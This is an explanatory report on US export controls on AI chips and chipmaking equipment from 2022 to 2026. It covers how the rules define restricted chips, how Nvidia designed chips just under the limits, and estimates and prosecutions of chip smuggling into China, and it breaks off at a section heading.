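# US export controls on AI chips and chipmaking equipment: what worked and what failed, 2022 to 2026

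## What do the controls restrict, and what were they meant to achieve?

Since 7 October 2022, the United States has restricted sales of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) chips, and the machines that make them, to China. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes the rules, decides who gets a licence and pursues violators. Companies need a licence to ship powerful AI chips to China, and for most of the period BIS was almost certain to refuse one. BIS later extended the controls to the fast memory that AI chips use, Chinese-owned companies outside China and, in November 2026, large-scale rental of chips over a network. It has also loosened the rules at times, because the Biden and Trump administrations disagreed about what the controls were for.

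### The chips and the companies behind them

An AI model like the one behind ChatGPT is a very large set of numbers. Training it means adjusting those numbers repeatedly, which takes an enormous amount of multiplication. An ordinary processor does a few calculations at a time, while a graphics processing unit (GPU), originally developed to draw images for video games, does thousands of simple ones at once. This suits AI, whose arithmetic can be divided into many simple calculations that run at the same time. Developers of the leading models link tens of thousands of these chips or more in a data centre and run them for weeks or months. They then need more chips to answer users' questions. The supply of chips therefore limits how large a model a company can train and how many people it can serve.

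Fast arithmetic is of little use if data reaches the chip too slowly. AI chips therefore have fast links to neighbouring chips and high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked layers of memory placed right beside the processor.

Very few companies can make any of this. Nvidia, in California, designs most of the world's AI chips, with AMD a distant rival. Neither owns a chip factory, so they send their designs to a foundry, a company that makes chips for others. For the most advanced designs, they have relied on TSMC in Taiwan. The HBM comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC and the memory makers buy their machines from another small group of companies. ASML, a Dutch company, dominates lithography, the step that prints the circuit pattern with light. It is the only seller of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the finest patterns,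 but it competes with Nikon and Canon of Japan in older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA in the United States and Tokyo Electron in Japan supply much of the equipment that deposits, etches and inspects the layers of a chip. China has companies at most of these stages, including Huawei, which designs AI chips, and the foundry SMIC, but in 2022 its factories still relied heavily on foreign machines.

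Software ties customers to a chipmaker's hardware. Developers write AI programs in frameworks such as PyTorch and TensorFlow, which run readily on Nvidia's software platform, CUDA. Huawei's chips use a different platform, CANN, built around the company's own framework, MindSpore. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington think tank ITIF, explains that switching platforms can cause costly delays, so a developer who has switched once may not want to switch back. That observation later became an argument for selling chips to China.

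An advanced AI chip may contain Korean memory and be made in a Taiwanese factory with Dutch machines. But nearly every stage of production uses American designs, software or tools, and the US rules depend on that.

### How the rules work

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) gets its authority to impose the controls from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. Under the Act, BIS maintains the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover goods and technology with both civilian and military uses. The Act exempts BIS from the usual duty to propose a rule, take public comments and delay the rule's effective date, so a new restriction can take effect on the day it is published.

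The EAR includes a control list, and each entry on it has a code. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) founded the system with *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), which created entry 3A090 for advanced AI chips, 4A090 for computers that contain them, and 3B090 for certain chipmaking machines. Each entry describes an item by its measurable properties. Asked what definition of AI BIS had used, Kendler (2022) answered in *Written Presentation of Assistant Secretary Thea D. Rozman Kendler* that the controls are based on the chip's technical parameters, not on a definition of AI. BIS has since had to revise those parameters.

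Listed items can still be exported, but exporters need a licence for certain destinations, and the licence review policy sets how officials judge each application. Under a "presumption of denial", officials refuse the licence unless the applicant can persuade them otherwise. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application on its facts. In 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) chose the presumption of denial for most applications. It kept case-by-case review for chip factories in China whose owners had their headquarters in the United States or certain friendly countries, a group that included Korean and Taiwanese manufacturers. In January 2026 BIS moved one class of Nvidia and AMD chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review but kept the licence requirement. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) forecast 100 more applications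 a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval.

Since 17 November 2023, the licence requirement for advanced chips has also depended on where the buyer or its parent company is headquartered. It covers companies headquartered in Macau or in any "D:5" country, the group under a US arms embargo, which includes China. A Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore therefore needs a licence just as its parent in Shenzhen does. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026) restates this point.

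The Entity List names organisations that the US government judges to be acting against US security or foreign policy interests, or to pose a significant risk of doing so. Exports to them need a licence even when the item is ordinary. A committee from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, adds names by majority vote and removes them only by unanimous vote. Companies can make the list harder to enforce by changing their names or buying through subsidiaries. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security published a rule to cover the affiliates of listed companies, then suspended it that November. Its *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolonged the suspension to 10 January 2027.

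So far this is law about exports from America, and most AI chips never touch American soil on their way to a customer. The foreign direct product rule deals with that. Take a company in Shanghai that designs an AI chip and orders it from a foundry in Taiwan. The EAR apply to the finished chip if three conditions hold:

- The chip meets the performance limits of the control list.
- It is the "direct product" of specified US technology or software, or of a factory whose essential equipment is itself such a product.
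- The party shipping it knows that it is bound for China.

The Taiwanese foundry then needs a US licence to send a Taiwanese-made chip to its Chinese designer. BIS had applied an earlier version of this requirement to Huawei since 2020. The 2022 rule added versions for advanced chips, for supercomputers and for 28 Chinese organisations already on the Entity List. BIS explained that factories outside the United States make many supercomputer parts with US technology, and that ordinary export controls would have missed them.

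The rule's reach depends heavily on the meaning of "knows". Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability, and officials may infer it from a person's wilful avoidance of the facts, according to a summary of the 2022 rule that Berkeley Lab, a US government research laboratory, wrote for its staff. A foundry therefore cannot escape the rule by not asking questions, though a customer with a good cover story may still get its chips made.

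The controls also restrict what "US persons" can do, even when the equipment involved is not subject to the EAR. For example, an American engineer needs a licence to service a Japanese machine in a Chinese factory that makes advanced chips, even if nothing in the machine brings it under the EAR. Kendler listed US persons as citizens, permanent residents and certain protected individuals, companies organised under US law together with their foreign branches, and anyone in the United States. She also said that a factory counted as advanced if it made processors with three-dimensional transistors at the 16- or 14-nanometre generation or below, working memory (DRAM) at 18 nanometres or less, or storage memory (NAND) of 128 layers or more. The 2022 rule also required a licence for every item subject to the EAR, including ordinary parts, when the exporter knew it was going to such a factory.

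BIS can also act without publishing a rule, by sending a single company a letter saying that a given product needs a licence. Nvidia and AMD announced that they had received such letters some weeks before the October 2022 rule, and the Trump administration used the same tool in April 2025.

The Bureau of Industry and Security published three main successors to the 2022 rule before the two rules of 2026: *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), which reused the 2022 rule's title; *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions* (December 2024); and *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025).

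| Date | Measure | Main effect |
|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | First rule | Licences for advanced AI chips, supercomputer parts and chipmaking machines bound for China; limits on US persons |
| October 2023 | Update, in force from 17 November | New chip definition, more countries, and coverage of Chinese-headquartered companies wherever they are |
| December 2024 | Memory and equipment rule | HBM added to the list; wider US reach over foreign-made chipmaking machines |
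| January 2025 | AI Diffusion Rule | Licences for AI chips worldwide, which BIS never enforced |
| April 2025 | Letter to Nvidia | Halt to sales of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China; the administration reversed course in July |
| January 2026 | Change of review policy | Case-by-case review for the Nvidia H200 and similar chips |
| November 2026 | Remote-access rule | Licences for chips going to data centres that supply large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies; formal repeal of the AI Diffusion Rule |

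### What officials wanted in 2022

In the 2022 rule, BIS justified the controls by saying that China was using advanced computing to speed up military decisions and logistics, to run autonomous systems for radar, jamming and signals intelligence, and to design and test weapons, including nuclear and hypersonic ones. It said China was also using it to surveil citizens without regard for basic human rights. The 28 organisations fit this description, and include national supercomputing centres, the National University of Defense Technology, and companies known for surveillance cameras or facial recognition, such as Dahua, SenseTime and Megvii.

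BIS said it restricted exports to all of China, and not just to its army and police, because of "military-civil fusion", the Chinese government's policy of removing the barriers between civilian research and commerce and the defence sector. If an exporter cannot tell which chips will end up in a weapons programme, a rule that applies only to known military buyers will stop few of them.

Three weeks before the rule, President Biden's national security adviser set out a broader aim in *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). He said the United States had long used a "sliding scale", content to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in foundational technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He cited that year's measures against Russia as proof that export controls could go beyond prevention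 to impose costs on an adversary and, over time, wear down its forces. Presenting the rule for BIS, Kendler told companies that the measures "seek to accomplish" the aim in Sullivan's speech. She also called them narrow in scope and promised the least possible effect on commerce.

Those statements are hard to reconcile. The largest possible lead in AI chips would be a lead over Chinese internet companies as well as the Chinese military, and a limit based on chip performance cannot separate the two. The two aims also require different tests of success. A laboratory simulating weapons probably needs far fewer chips than a company training a leading AI model, so a leak of a few thousand chips could defeat the military aim while barely affecting the broader one. Outside lawyers have tended to read the policy as Sullivan described it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting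 GPU Remote Access* (2026) describes four years of controls expanding "in fits and starts" to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can get for frontier AI, both military and civilian.

### Keeping China dependent

From mid-2025, Trump administration officials began to describe a different purpose. In a July television interview reported by Quartz, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said that China was quite capable of building its own chips and that the United States should stay one step ahead so that Chinese customers kept buying American ones. The idea was to sell China enough chips that its developers "get addicted to the American technology stack". David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, wanted to take market share from Huawei, though he too opposed selling the best chips, according to *US Shouldn’t Be Selling Its Best Chips to China, Sacks Says* (Lowe, 2025).

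The reasoning depends on the software ties that ITIF described. If Chinese developers stay on CUDA, Huawei has fewer customers, less money for research and fewer programmers improving its platform. The reasoning also depends on the Chinese government's cooperation. In December 2025, days after President Trump said he would allow sales of the H200, Sacks doubted that China would cooperate. "They're rejecting our chips," he said, according to Bloomberg's *China Is ‘Rejecting’ H200, Outfoxing US Strategy, Sacks Says* (2025).

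A large Chinese order for Nvidia chips would be a policy failure under Sullivan's aim but a success under Lutnick's. The House Select Committee on the CCP (2025), a congressional committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party, tried to combine the two aims in a letter to Lutnick that August. It proposed selling China only chips marginally better than the best it could make in quantity, and holding its total computing power to 10% of the American level. The proposal includes a numerical measure of success, which officials have seldom offered. But its two parts conflict, because a buyer held to a tenth of its rival's computing power has a strong reason to look for another supplier.

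In November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) returned to the aim of denial. It wrote in *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) that the new restrictions would undermine the ability of companies from China and other embargoed countries to train advanced models on US chips. (The text uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier rules used "AI", because a presidential order changed the official term.) BIS also exempted commercial recommender systems, the software that picks products or videos for a user, because it did not consider them a comparable threat to security. The 2022 chip limits could not distinguish between uses in this way.

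### Measuring success

With aims this unsettled, no single number can settle whether the controls worked. Four yardsticks cover most of the public evidence.

Computing power is the most direct measure of the controls' effect. Analysts convert different chips into H100-equivalents, where one unit is the power of a single Nvidia H100, and add up what China bought legally, smuggled, rented abroad and made at home. Chipmaking ability covers how fine a pattern Chinese factories can print, how many of the chips on each silicon wafer work, and how much the factories still rely on foreign machines and memory. AI capability is the gap between the best Chinese and American models, usually expressed in months. The drawbacks include lost sales for American and allied companies, friction with allied governments, and any push the controls gave to China's own chip industry. None of these directly shows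 whether the controls achieved their military aim of 2022. Weapons laboratories keep their computing secret, so outsiders have to use China's total computing power as a rough stand-in.

All four require a comparison with what would have happened without the controls, which nobody can observe. Suppose China's stock of AI computing power triples over two years while the rules are in force. If it would otherwise have grown tenfold, the controls prevented more than three-quarters of the growth, but if it would have tripled anyway, they achieved nothing.

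A simple before-and-after comparison can misstate the controls' effects for several reasons. China had been investing state money heavily in its chip industry since 2014, and Huawei lost its access to TSMC in 2020, so not every Chinese advance after October 2022 is a reaction to that month's rules. Chinese buyers who expected tighter limits stocked up early, which raised sales before a rule and lowered them afterward. Nvidia's lost Chinese revenue overstates its loss, because while AI chips were scarce it could sell elsewhere much of what it could not sell in China. The Chinese government's own decisions also affect the outcomes. If Sacks was right that China was rejecting the H200, low sales of that chip reflect Chinese policy at least as much as US policy.

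The right baseline also depends on the question. Judging the controls as a whole means comparing them with a world in which Nvidia sold freely to China after 2022, while judging the loosening of January 2026 means comparing it with the presumption of denial that BIS had applied until then. A chip sale that looks like a leak against one baseline may look like a deliberate choice against the other.

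## How do you define a chip that may not be sold?

The version of control-list entry 3A090 that BIS published in October 2022 covered only AI chips that scored at least 4,800 on a measure of arithmetic performance and had links to other chips that carried at least 600 gigabytes per second. Within about a month, Nvidia had a product for China that met the first threshold but not the second. BIS rewrote the entry a year later, and Nvidia designed another chip to fit under the new limits.

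### The test of October 2022

The arithmetic measure multiplies the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, by the bit length, which is the number of binary digits in each value it works on. AI chips can usually do about twice as many operations on 8-bit numbers as on the more precise 16-bit ones, so a plain count would roughly double if the maker quoted the 8-bit figure. Multiplying by the bit length cancels this out. In BIS's example, 600 trillion operations per second at 8 bits and 300 trillion at 16 bits both come to 4,800.

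The figure is a theoretical peak, with every part of the chip busy at once, and BIS takes the highest value that the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that recent Nvidia chips can work faster when at least two of every four values are zero. Nvidia's datasheets list the resulting doubled speed, but BIS counts only the "dense" figure, which excludes this speedup.

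The rule included the 600-gigabyte test because the chips training a large model constantly exchange intermediate results, and if the links are slow, expensive processors sit idle. Nvidia (2020) advertised that the links in its A100 servers ran at 600 gigabytes per second, almost ten times the speed of the standard connection inside a server, so that a whole machine could work as "a single gigantic GPU". The A100 scored 4,992 on the arithmetic test, 4% over the limit, and met the link limit exactly. It looks very much as if BIS set both limits with that chip in mind.

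The rule was narrow because it covered only chips with both high computing power and fast links. It didn't cover powerful processors with slow links, or networking chips with fast links but little computing power. A designer could therefore keep a chip outside the rule by reducing only one of the two.

### Slower links, same arithmetic

Nvidia reduced its chips' link speed to comply with the rule. The A800 was an A100 with slower links, and the H800 was an H100 with slower links. The H100, introduced in 2022, was much faster than the A100. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the silicon as basically identical to that of the restricted versions. The lower speed had to be permanent rather than a software setting, because the rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the faster links.

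Nvidia also cut the H800's performance in 64-bit arithmetic, the high-precision kind that scientific simulations use. The cut made no difference under 3A090, which counts only a chip's highest score across all bit lengths, because AI chips score highest on low-precision arithmetic. The score is therefore an odd measure of a chip's usefulness for the weapons simulations that BIS cited in 2022, and a much better measure of its usefulness for training AI models.

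The H800 lost no performance on that kind of arithmetic. It scored more than three times the limit, but a Chinese company could buy any number of them unless another rule, such as the Entity List, prevented it. Slower links lengthen training, but engineers can recover much of the lost time by having the chips calculate while data is in transit, as the Chinese company DeepSeek did with its H800s. In October 2023 the Bureau of Industry and Security wrote that it had learned chips outside the rule offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability".

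### The repair of October 2023

BIS dropped the link test. (Its replies to public comments say that it "retains this parameter", but the new text of 3A090 has no link speed in it. A similar measure survives only in 3A991, a much weaker entry for lesser chips.) It also tidied up the arithmetic. Companies had complained that the word "operation" had no agreed meaning, and the 2022 text had taken the bit length from the longest input or output. That was ambiguous for chips that multiply 16-bit numbers and add up the results in 32 bits. The 2023 text counts one specific calculation, a multiplication followed by an addition, and takes the bit length from the numbers going into the multiplication. The result is total processing performance, or TPP:

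TPP = 2 × (trillions of multiply-and-add calculations per second) × bit length

The 2 is there because the industry counts a multiplication and an addition as two operations. For most chips, TPP is the dense speed on the datasheet times the bit length.

A limit of 4,800 TPP with no link test would have caught the A800 and the H800, but it would have been easy to get around. If Nvidia had cut the H100 design into quarters and sold each as a separate chip, each would have had a TPP of about 3,960, below the limit, and four wired together would have matched an H100's TPP. Officials briefing reporters called this a chiplet workaround, according to Export Compliance Daily's *New China Chip Controls Designed to Target Loopholes, Will Be Continually Updated* (2023).

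BIS's answer was performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its silicon area in square millimetres. Cutting a chip into quarters divides both its TPP and its area by four, so the density stays the same. The definition counts only silicon made with modern three-dimensional transistors. Without that condition, a designer could have lowered the density by attaching cheap, older silicon that did very little.

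3A090 uses two measures to define an upper tier (paragraph a) and a lower tier (paragraph b). The limits below apply to chips designed or marketed for data centres.

| TPP | Density below 1.6 | 1.6 to below 3.2 | 3.2 to below 5.92 | 5.92 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 1,600 | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered | Not covered |
| 1,600 to below 2,400 | Not covered | Not covered | Lower tier | Upper tier |
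| 2,400 to below 4,800 | Not covered | Lower tier | Lower tier | Upper tier |
| 4,800 or more | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier | Upper tier |

Splitting a chip into smaller ones still avoids the controls if each has a TPP below 1,600, whatever its density. But matching one H100 would take ten such chips, each with its own memory and links. The uncovered cell in the 2,400 row is impractical, because a chip with nearly 4,800 TPP and a density under 1.6 would need about 3,000 square millimetres of silicon, while the A100, a very large chip, has 826. The one attractive target left for a designer is a chip just under 2,400 TPP with a density below 3.2.

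The lower tier covered what officials called "gray-zone" chips, which were too weak for the main limit but still useful to a well-funded company training a large model. An exporter could ship them to China without a licence under an exception called Notified Advanced Computing. The exporter had to notify BIS before the first shipment of an order, and BIS and other agencies had 25 days to object. The exception did not cover military buyers. BIS expected 3,000 notifications a year, but only 200 more licence applications from the rule's wider licence requirements.

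BIS treated gaming chips separately because the fastest of them do the same kind of arithmetic as AI chips. A chip that its maker neither designs nor markets for data centres is outside 3A090 if its TPP is below 4,800, whatever its performance density. At 4,800 or above, it is covered but can use the notification procedure. The distinction depends partly on how the maker markets the chip, and a buyer can still put gaming cards in a data centre. BIS was apparently dissatisfied with the distinction too, since it asked the public for a more specific definition in the same document.

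### Five chips against two rules

The table below applies both rules to the five chips that matter most here. Speeds are in trillions of dense 16-bit operations per second.

| Chip | Speed | TPP | Silicon area (mm²) | Density | Links (GB/s) | October 2022 rule | October 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | 600 | Covered | Upper tier |
| A800 | 312 | 4,992 | 826 | 6.0 | Below 600 | Not covered | Upper tier |
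| H100 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | 900 | Covered | Upper tier |
| H800 | 989.5 | 15,832 | 814 | 19.4 | Below 600 | Not covered | Upper tier |
| H20 | 148 | 2,368 | 814 | 2.9 | 900 | Not covered | Not covered |

The A100's speed and link speeds come from Nvidia's datasheet, and its area comes from Nvidia's description of the chip. Nvidia lists the H100 at 1,979 trillion operations per second, which includes the speedup from skipping zeros, so its dense speed is half that. The A800 and H800 rows rest on the assumption that these chips use the same silicon as the A100 and H100. The H20's speed and the link speeds of the H20 and H100 come from Chiao's *GPU Performance (Data Sheets) Quick Reference (2023)*.

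The least certain number is the silicon area of 814 square millimetres. EvoKernel's *NVIDIA H200 SXM 141GB* gives it for the H200, which belongs to the same "Hopper" generation as the H100, H800 and H20, and the table uses it for all of them. The results do not depend on it much, since the H20's density would exceed 3.2 only if its silicon were smaller than 740 square millimetres.

The H20 passed with 32 points of TPP to spare, or 1.3%. At 2,400 TPP, a chip of the same size would have had a density of only 2.95, so the density limit was not the constraint. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry newsletter, reported soon after the rule came out that Nvidia already had samples of the H20 and two smaller chips, the L20 and L2, and would begin mass production within a month. It described Nvidia as "perfectly straddling the line" on peak performance and density.

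The H800 matched the H100's AI computing performance but had slower links between chips. The H20 had 15% of that performance but kept the H100's full link speed of 900 gigabytes per second, 50% above the 2022 limit. BIS allowed this because it no longer used link speed to decide which chips to restrict. Matching one H100's TPP takes almost seven H20s, and the rule did not cap how many a customer could buy. Density limits cannot prevent customers from pooling chips this way, but they make it expensive, because the seven H20s use nearly seven times the silicon and each has its own high-bandwidth memory.

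### What the numbers left out

Neither the 2022 rule nor the 2023 rule measured how fast a chip can read its own memory. The 2022 link test excluded traffic to and from "volatile memories", the working memory that holds a model while it runs. BIS removed the link test in 2023 and did not add a test for memory, so Nvidia could give the H20 more and faster memory than the H100. By Chiao's figures, the H20 has 96 gigabytes of memory and can read it at 4.0 terabytes per second, compared with 80 gigabytes at up to 3.35 terabytes per second for the H100.

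For running a trained model, memory often matters more than arithmetic. A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of one) at a time, and for each token the chip has to read essentially the whole model. A model of 70 billion numbers stored at 8 bits each fills 70 gigabytes, and each new token requires about two operations per number, or 140 billion. On an H100, the reading takes about 21 milliseconds and the arithmetic less than a tenth of a millisecond. On an H20, the reading takes 17.5 milliseconds and the arithmetic about half a millisecond. The H20's arithmetic is nearly seven times slower, but this has little effect on the total time because the reading takes so much longer.

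By this rough sum the H20 writes about 19% faster than the H100. SemiAnalysis put its advantage in running language models at over 20%.

The advantage depends on how many people the chip serves at once. The chip can read the model from memory once for a whole batch of users, but each user adds arithmetic. In this example, arithmetic starts to limit the H20 at about 37 users and the H100 at nearly 300, and the H20 falls behind the H100 at about 45. Long conversations shift the balance back towards the H20, because each one needs its own memory and the H20 has 26 gigabytes left after loading the model, compared with 10 on the H100. But the H20 is slow to process long prompts, because the chip processes all of a prompt's tokens together, which requires a lot of arithmetic at once.

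Training, like processing a prompt, is limited by arithmetic speed, because the chip works on thousands of tokens each time it reads the model from memory. The H20 has 15% of the H100's arithmetic speed, so it trains models at close to 15% of the H100's pace.

Whether this was a mistake depends on what BIS was trying to do in 2023. It justified the new limits almost entirely by the danger of China training advanced models, and the H20 was a poor chip for training. By that standard the limits worked. They did much less to limit China's ability to run the models it already had, because TPP is a poor measure of how well a chip does that. According to Nvidia's specifications, the H200 has the same TPP as the H100, so the two are treated the same under 3A090. But the H200 has more memory, 141 gigabytes, and reads it faster, at 4.8 terabytes per second.

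The December 2024 control on high-bandwidth memory did not restrict the H20, because it did not cover memory already packaged with a processor. Chinese companies needed a licence to buy the same memory separately.

### How large a gap the limits allow

Del Sozzo and colleagues at MIT applied the American limits to the data-centre chips that Nvidia had released since the mid-2000s. They compared the fastest chip Nvidia could export with the fastest it sold anywhere, which by 2025 was the B300. Under the 2022 rule, the B300 had 3.54 times the TPP of the fastest exportable chip. Under the later limits, it had 23.6 times as much. They attribute the later limits to the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, but the limits for processors date from October 2023.

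When President Trump agreed in December 2025 to let Nvidia sell the H200 to approved customers in China, the gap fell back to 3.54. The group notes that this matches the 2022 gap. The two match because the H200 has the same TPP as the H800, the best chip under the 2022 rule (see the table above). On this measure, the decision returned the limits to where they were before the 2023 repair, though the H200 also has fast memory. The H200 is also better value for buyers than the H20. The B300 offers 5.16 times as much TPP per dollar as the H20, but only 2.57 times as much as the H200.

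These ratios compare single chips, so they are a poor guide to how much computing power China has. A buyer can make up for weaker chips by using more of them. The calculation also assumes that the controls are effective and that nobody outside their reach sells a comparable chip. As the group points out, it leaves out memory, and the H20 had faster memory than the H100.

### Should the limits move?

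The same study found that the 16-bit speed of Nvidia's best data-centre chips doubled every 1.43 years. At that rate, the best chips become seven times faster in four years, and a fixed limit falls behind them by the same factor. Memory bandwidth doubled only about every 3.3 years, so it slightly more than doubles in four. Fixed limits on arithmetic speed therefore become more restrictive each year, and unregulated memory accounts for more of an export chip's value.

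A fixed limit suits anyone who shares Sullivan's aim of the largest possible lead, because the gap widens without BIS having to do anything, and it lets companies know years ahead what they may sell. It also makes sense if the worry is a particular capability. If a given amount of computing is enough to simulate a weapon, it is just as dangerous after Nvidia releases a faster chip.

The limits stay fixed while chips improve. Gaming chips are getting faster and approaching a TPP of 4,800, where their exemption ends. BIS said it wrote the exemption to keep the new limits from covering more and more ordinary chips over time, but the exemption has a fixed ceiling too. Chinese chips are also improving. Chiao's 2023 comparison includes a Huawei accelerator rated at 320 trillion operations per second at 16 bits, or a TPP of 5,120. On paper, Huawei already had a chip too powerful for Nvidia to sell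 to China, with more than twice the H20's processing performance.

That is the case for tying the limit to what China can make, as the House Select Committee proposed in 2025 with its "marginally better" standard. But China may be able to make a good chip without being able to make many of them. Del Sozzo and colleagues cite an estimate that Huawei's production capacity in 2025 was 5.3% of Nvidia's. If BIS raised the limit each time Huawei announced a faster chip, American sales could fill a shortage that Huawei could not. The committee allowed for this by counting only chips that China could make in quantity. That is the right test, but it is much harder to apply because it requires a reliable estimate of Chinese factory output, which chip datasheets don't provide.

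Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo said in October 2023 that the administration planned to update the rules "at least annually", according to Export Compliance Daily. But the AI Diffusion Rule, issued fifteen months later, kept the same limits on total processing performance (TPP) and performance density.

### Bright lines and brochure speeds

An official at that briefing called the 2023 limits a "bright line". A bright line lets a sales office in California and a foundry in Taiwan do the same calculation and get the same answer. Many companies had found the rules baffling, and one told BIS that only a small group of specialists could follow the 2022 version. BIS considered publishing a practitioner's guide to the calculation but decided to simplify the calculation instead. The drawback of a bright line is that a company that knows exactly where it is can design a product just below it, as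 with the H20, which was 1.3% under the limit.

Case-by-case review removes that certainty, but it lets officials consider the memory, the customer and the size of the order, and refuse a chip that technically meets the limits but defeats their purpose. Review also takes time and staff, and decisions can change with a new administration or after lobbying by a well-connected chief executive. The notification procedure was an attempt to combine the two approaches, with a quick review for chips near the limit and a licence requirement for anything above it. The H20 fell just outside the range that required Nvidia to notify BIS. A wider range would have given BIS a chance to object before the chip went on sale, but it would also have meant more paperwork for ordinary products.

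BIS could also have tested chips on an actual model instead of relying on advertised peak speeds, but the results would have depended on the model and task chosen. Real performance depends on memory, links and software as well as arithmetic, so a test of text generation would have revealed the H20's strength immediately. The H20 has about 15% of the H100's speed in training but around 120% when writing text for a few users, and no single figure captures both. Results also improve as programmers learn to use a chip, so one that was under the limit when sold might exceed it a year later. Peak speed is a crude measure, but it is known before the first sale and does not change. Nvidia also has little reason to understate it, because it uses the same figures to sell to other customers. BIS would probably have done better to keep peak speed and add memory bandwidth, which is also on the datasheet.

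In 2023, BIS raised the more radical idea of limiting how many chips can work together. It asked for proposals for hardware that could run in a group of up to, for example, 256 chips but could exchange data with anything outside the group at no more than one gigabyte per second in at least one direction. Each chip would carry a tamper-proof key to identify itself to the others in its group. Such chips could then be exempt from 3A090, because they would be good for small and medium-sized jobs but useless for training the largest models. This would address officials' concern directly, whereas TPP only approximates it. It would also require chipmakers to build protections that a determined government could not defeat, and BIS asked for evidence that this was possible.

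However the rule defines a banned chip, much depends on how quickly BIS responds when a company finds a way around it. The link-speed gap stayed open for just over 13 months, from 7 October 2022 to 17 November 2023. The H20 was legal for about 17 months, from the day the new limits took effect until the government's letter to Nvidia in April 2025, and the administration reversed that decision in July. Nvidia had the A800 ready in about a month and samples of the H20 about as quickly.

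When companies asked for more notice before rules took effect, BIS replied that a six-month delay in 2022 would have given Chinese buyers time to acquire key chipmaking machines and stockpile parts for supercomputers. The link-speed gap lasted more than twice that long, and a new rule does not recover the chips Nvidia sold in the meantime.

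## How many restricted chips were smuggled into China?

Nvidia designed the H800 and the H20 so that it could sell them to China legally, but smugglers also brought in restricted chips, including the H100 and the newer B200, from the "Blackwell" generation that followed Hopper. The number smuggled can only be estimated. The fullest estimate is in *Diversion and resale* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing power behind AI. It puts the total at about 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is roughly a third of China's AI computing power at the time and 3% of the world's. Epoch AI counted only hardware that physically entered China, not chips abroad that Chinese companies rented.

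### How chips leave the legal trade

Nvidia often has no dealings with the company that ends up using its chips. A chip usually goes first to an assembler such as Supermicro, Dell or Asus, which builds it into a server, typically with seven other chips. The assembler sells the server to a reseller or to a company that runs data centres. That company may use the server itself, rent it out or sell it on.

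Each additional sale between a seller and the end user makes it harder to hold that seller responsible, because under the US rules much depends on whether the seller "knows" where the goods are going. An assembler with an order from a Shanghai address plainly knows, but Nvidia may not if it is two sales away from a Malaysian buyer who later resells. Tom's Hardware points out that a company can follow its immediate customers and perhaps the next buyers, but tracing every product to its end user would cost too much and might drive away legitimate clients. Each seller also earns the same amount whoever the end user is.

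New York Times reporters found dozens of suppliers trading in advanced AI chips in Shenzhen in 2024. Nvidia and other American companies said that they followed the rules but could not control their entire distribution chain, according to The Decoder. The reporters found no evidence that the chips had come directly from Nvidia.

Nvidia does check some orders. A broker calling himself William arranged a $120 million order for 2,400 H100s, which was so large that Nvidia required its own staff to inspect the installation. Epoch AI still counts those chips as diverted.

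The trade in smuggled chips is easiest to see in China, because Chinese law does not forbid selling chips that America restricts. Sellers can advertise there, and much of the public evidence comes from reporters who answered their advertisements.

### Supermicro

The largest case concerns Supermicro, a Californian server maker. In March 2026 US prosecutors charged its co-founder Yih-Shyan Liaw, a manager in its Taiwan office named Ruei-Tsang Chang, and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology*, the three had a company in Southeast Asia, which prosecutors call "Company-1", order servers as if for its own use and then sent them on to China. Prosecutors say the defendants also deceived Supermicro's compliance staff, in part by showing auditors thousands of non-working replicas.

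Company-1 in this case bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors specifically say that at least $510 million worth was shipped to China between late April and mid-May 2025. Press reports often confuse the two sums. Prosecutors also allege that Company-1 had no capacity to store or use so much hardware and that most of it went on to China, but they don't say how much. Epoch AI converts the $2.5 billion into about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents. At the same rate, $510 million comes to roughly 29,000 H100-equivalents, so estimates of the size of this case can differ by a factor of nearly five depending on which sum is used.

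Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026. Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and Chang is a fugitive. Prosecutors have not charged Supermicro, which blames "three rogue individuals" for getting around its controls, according to The Straits Times' *US alleges Chinese CEO worked with S’pore-based Megaspeed to divert Nvidia technology* (2026).

### Megaspeed

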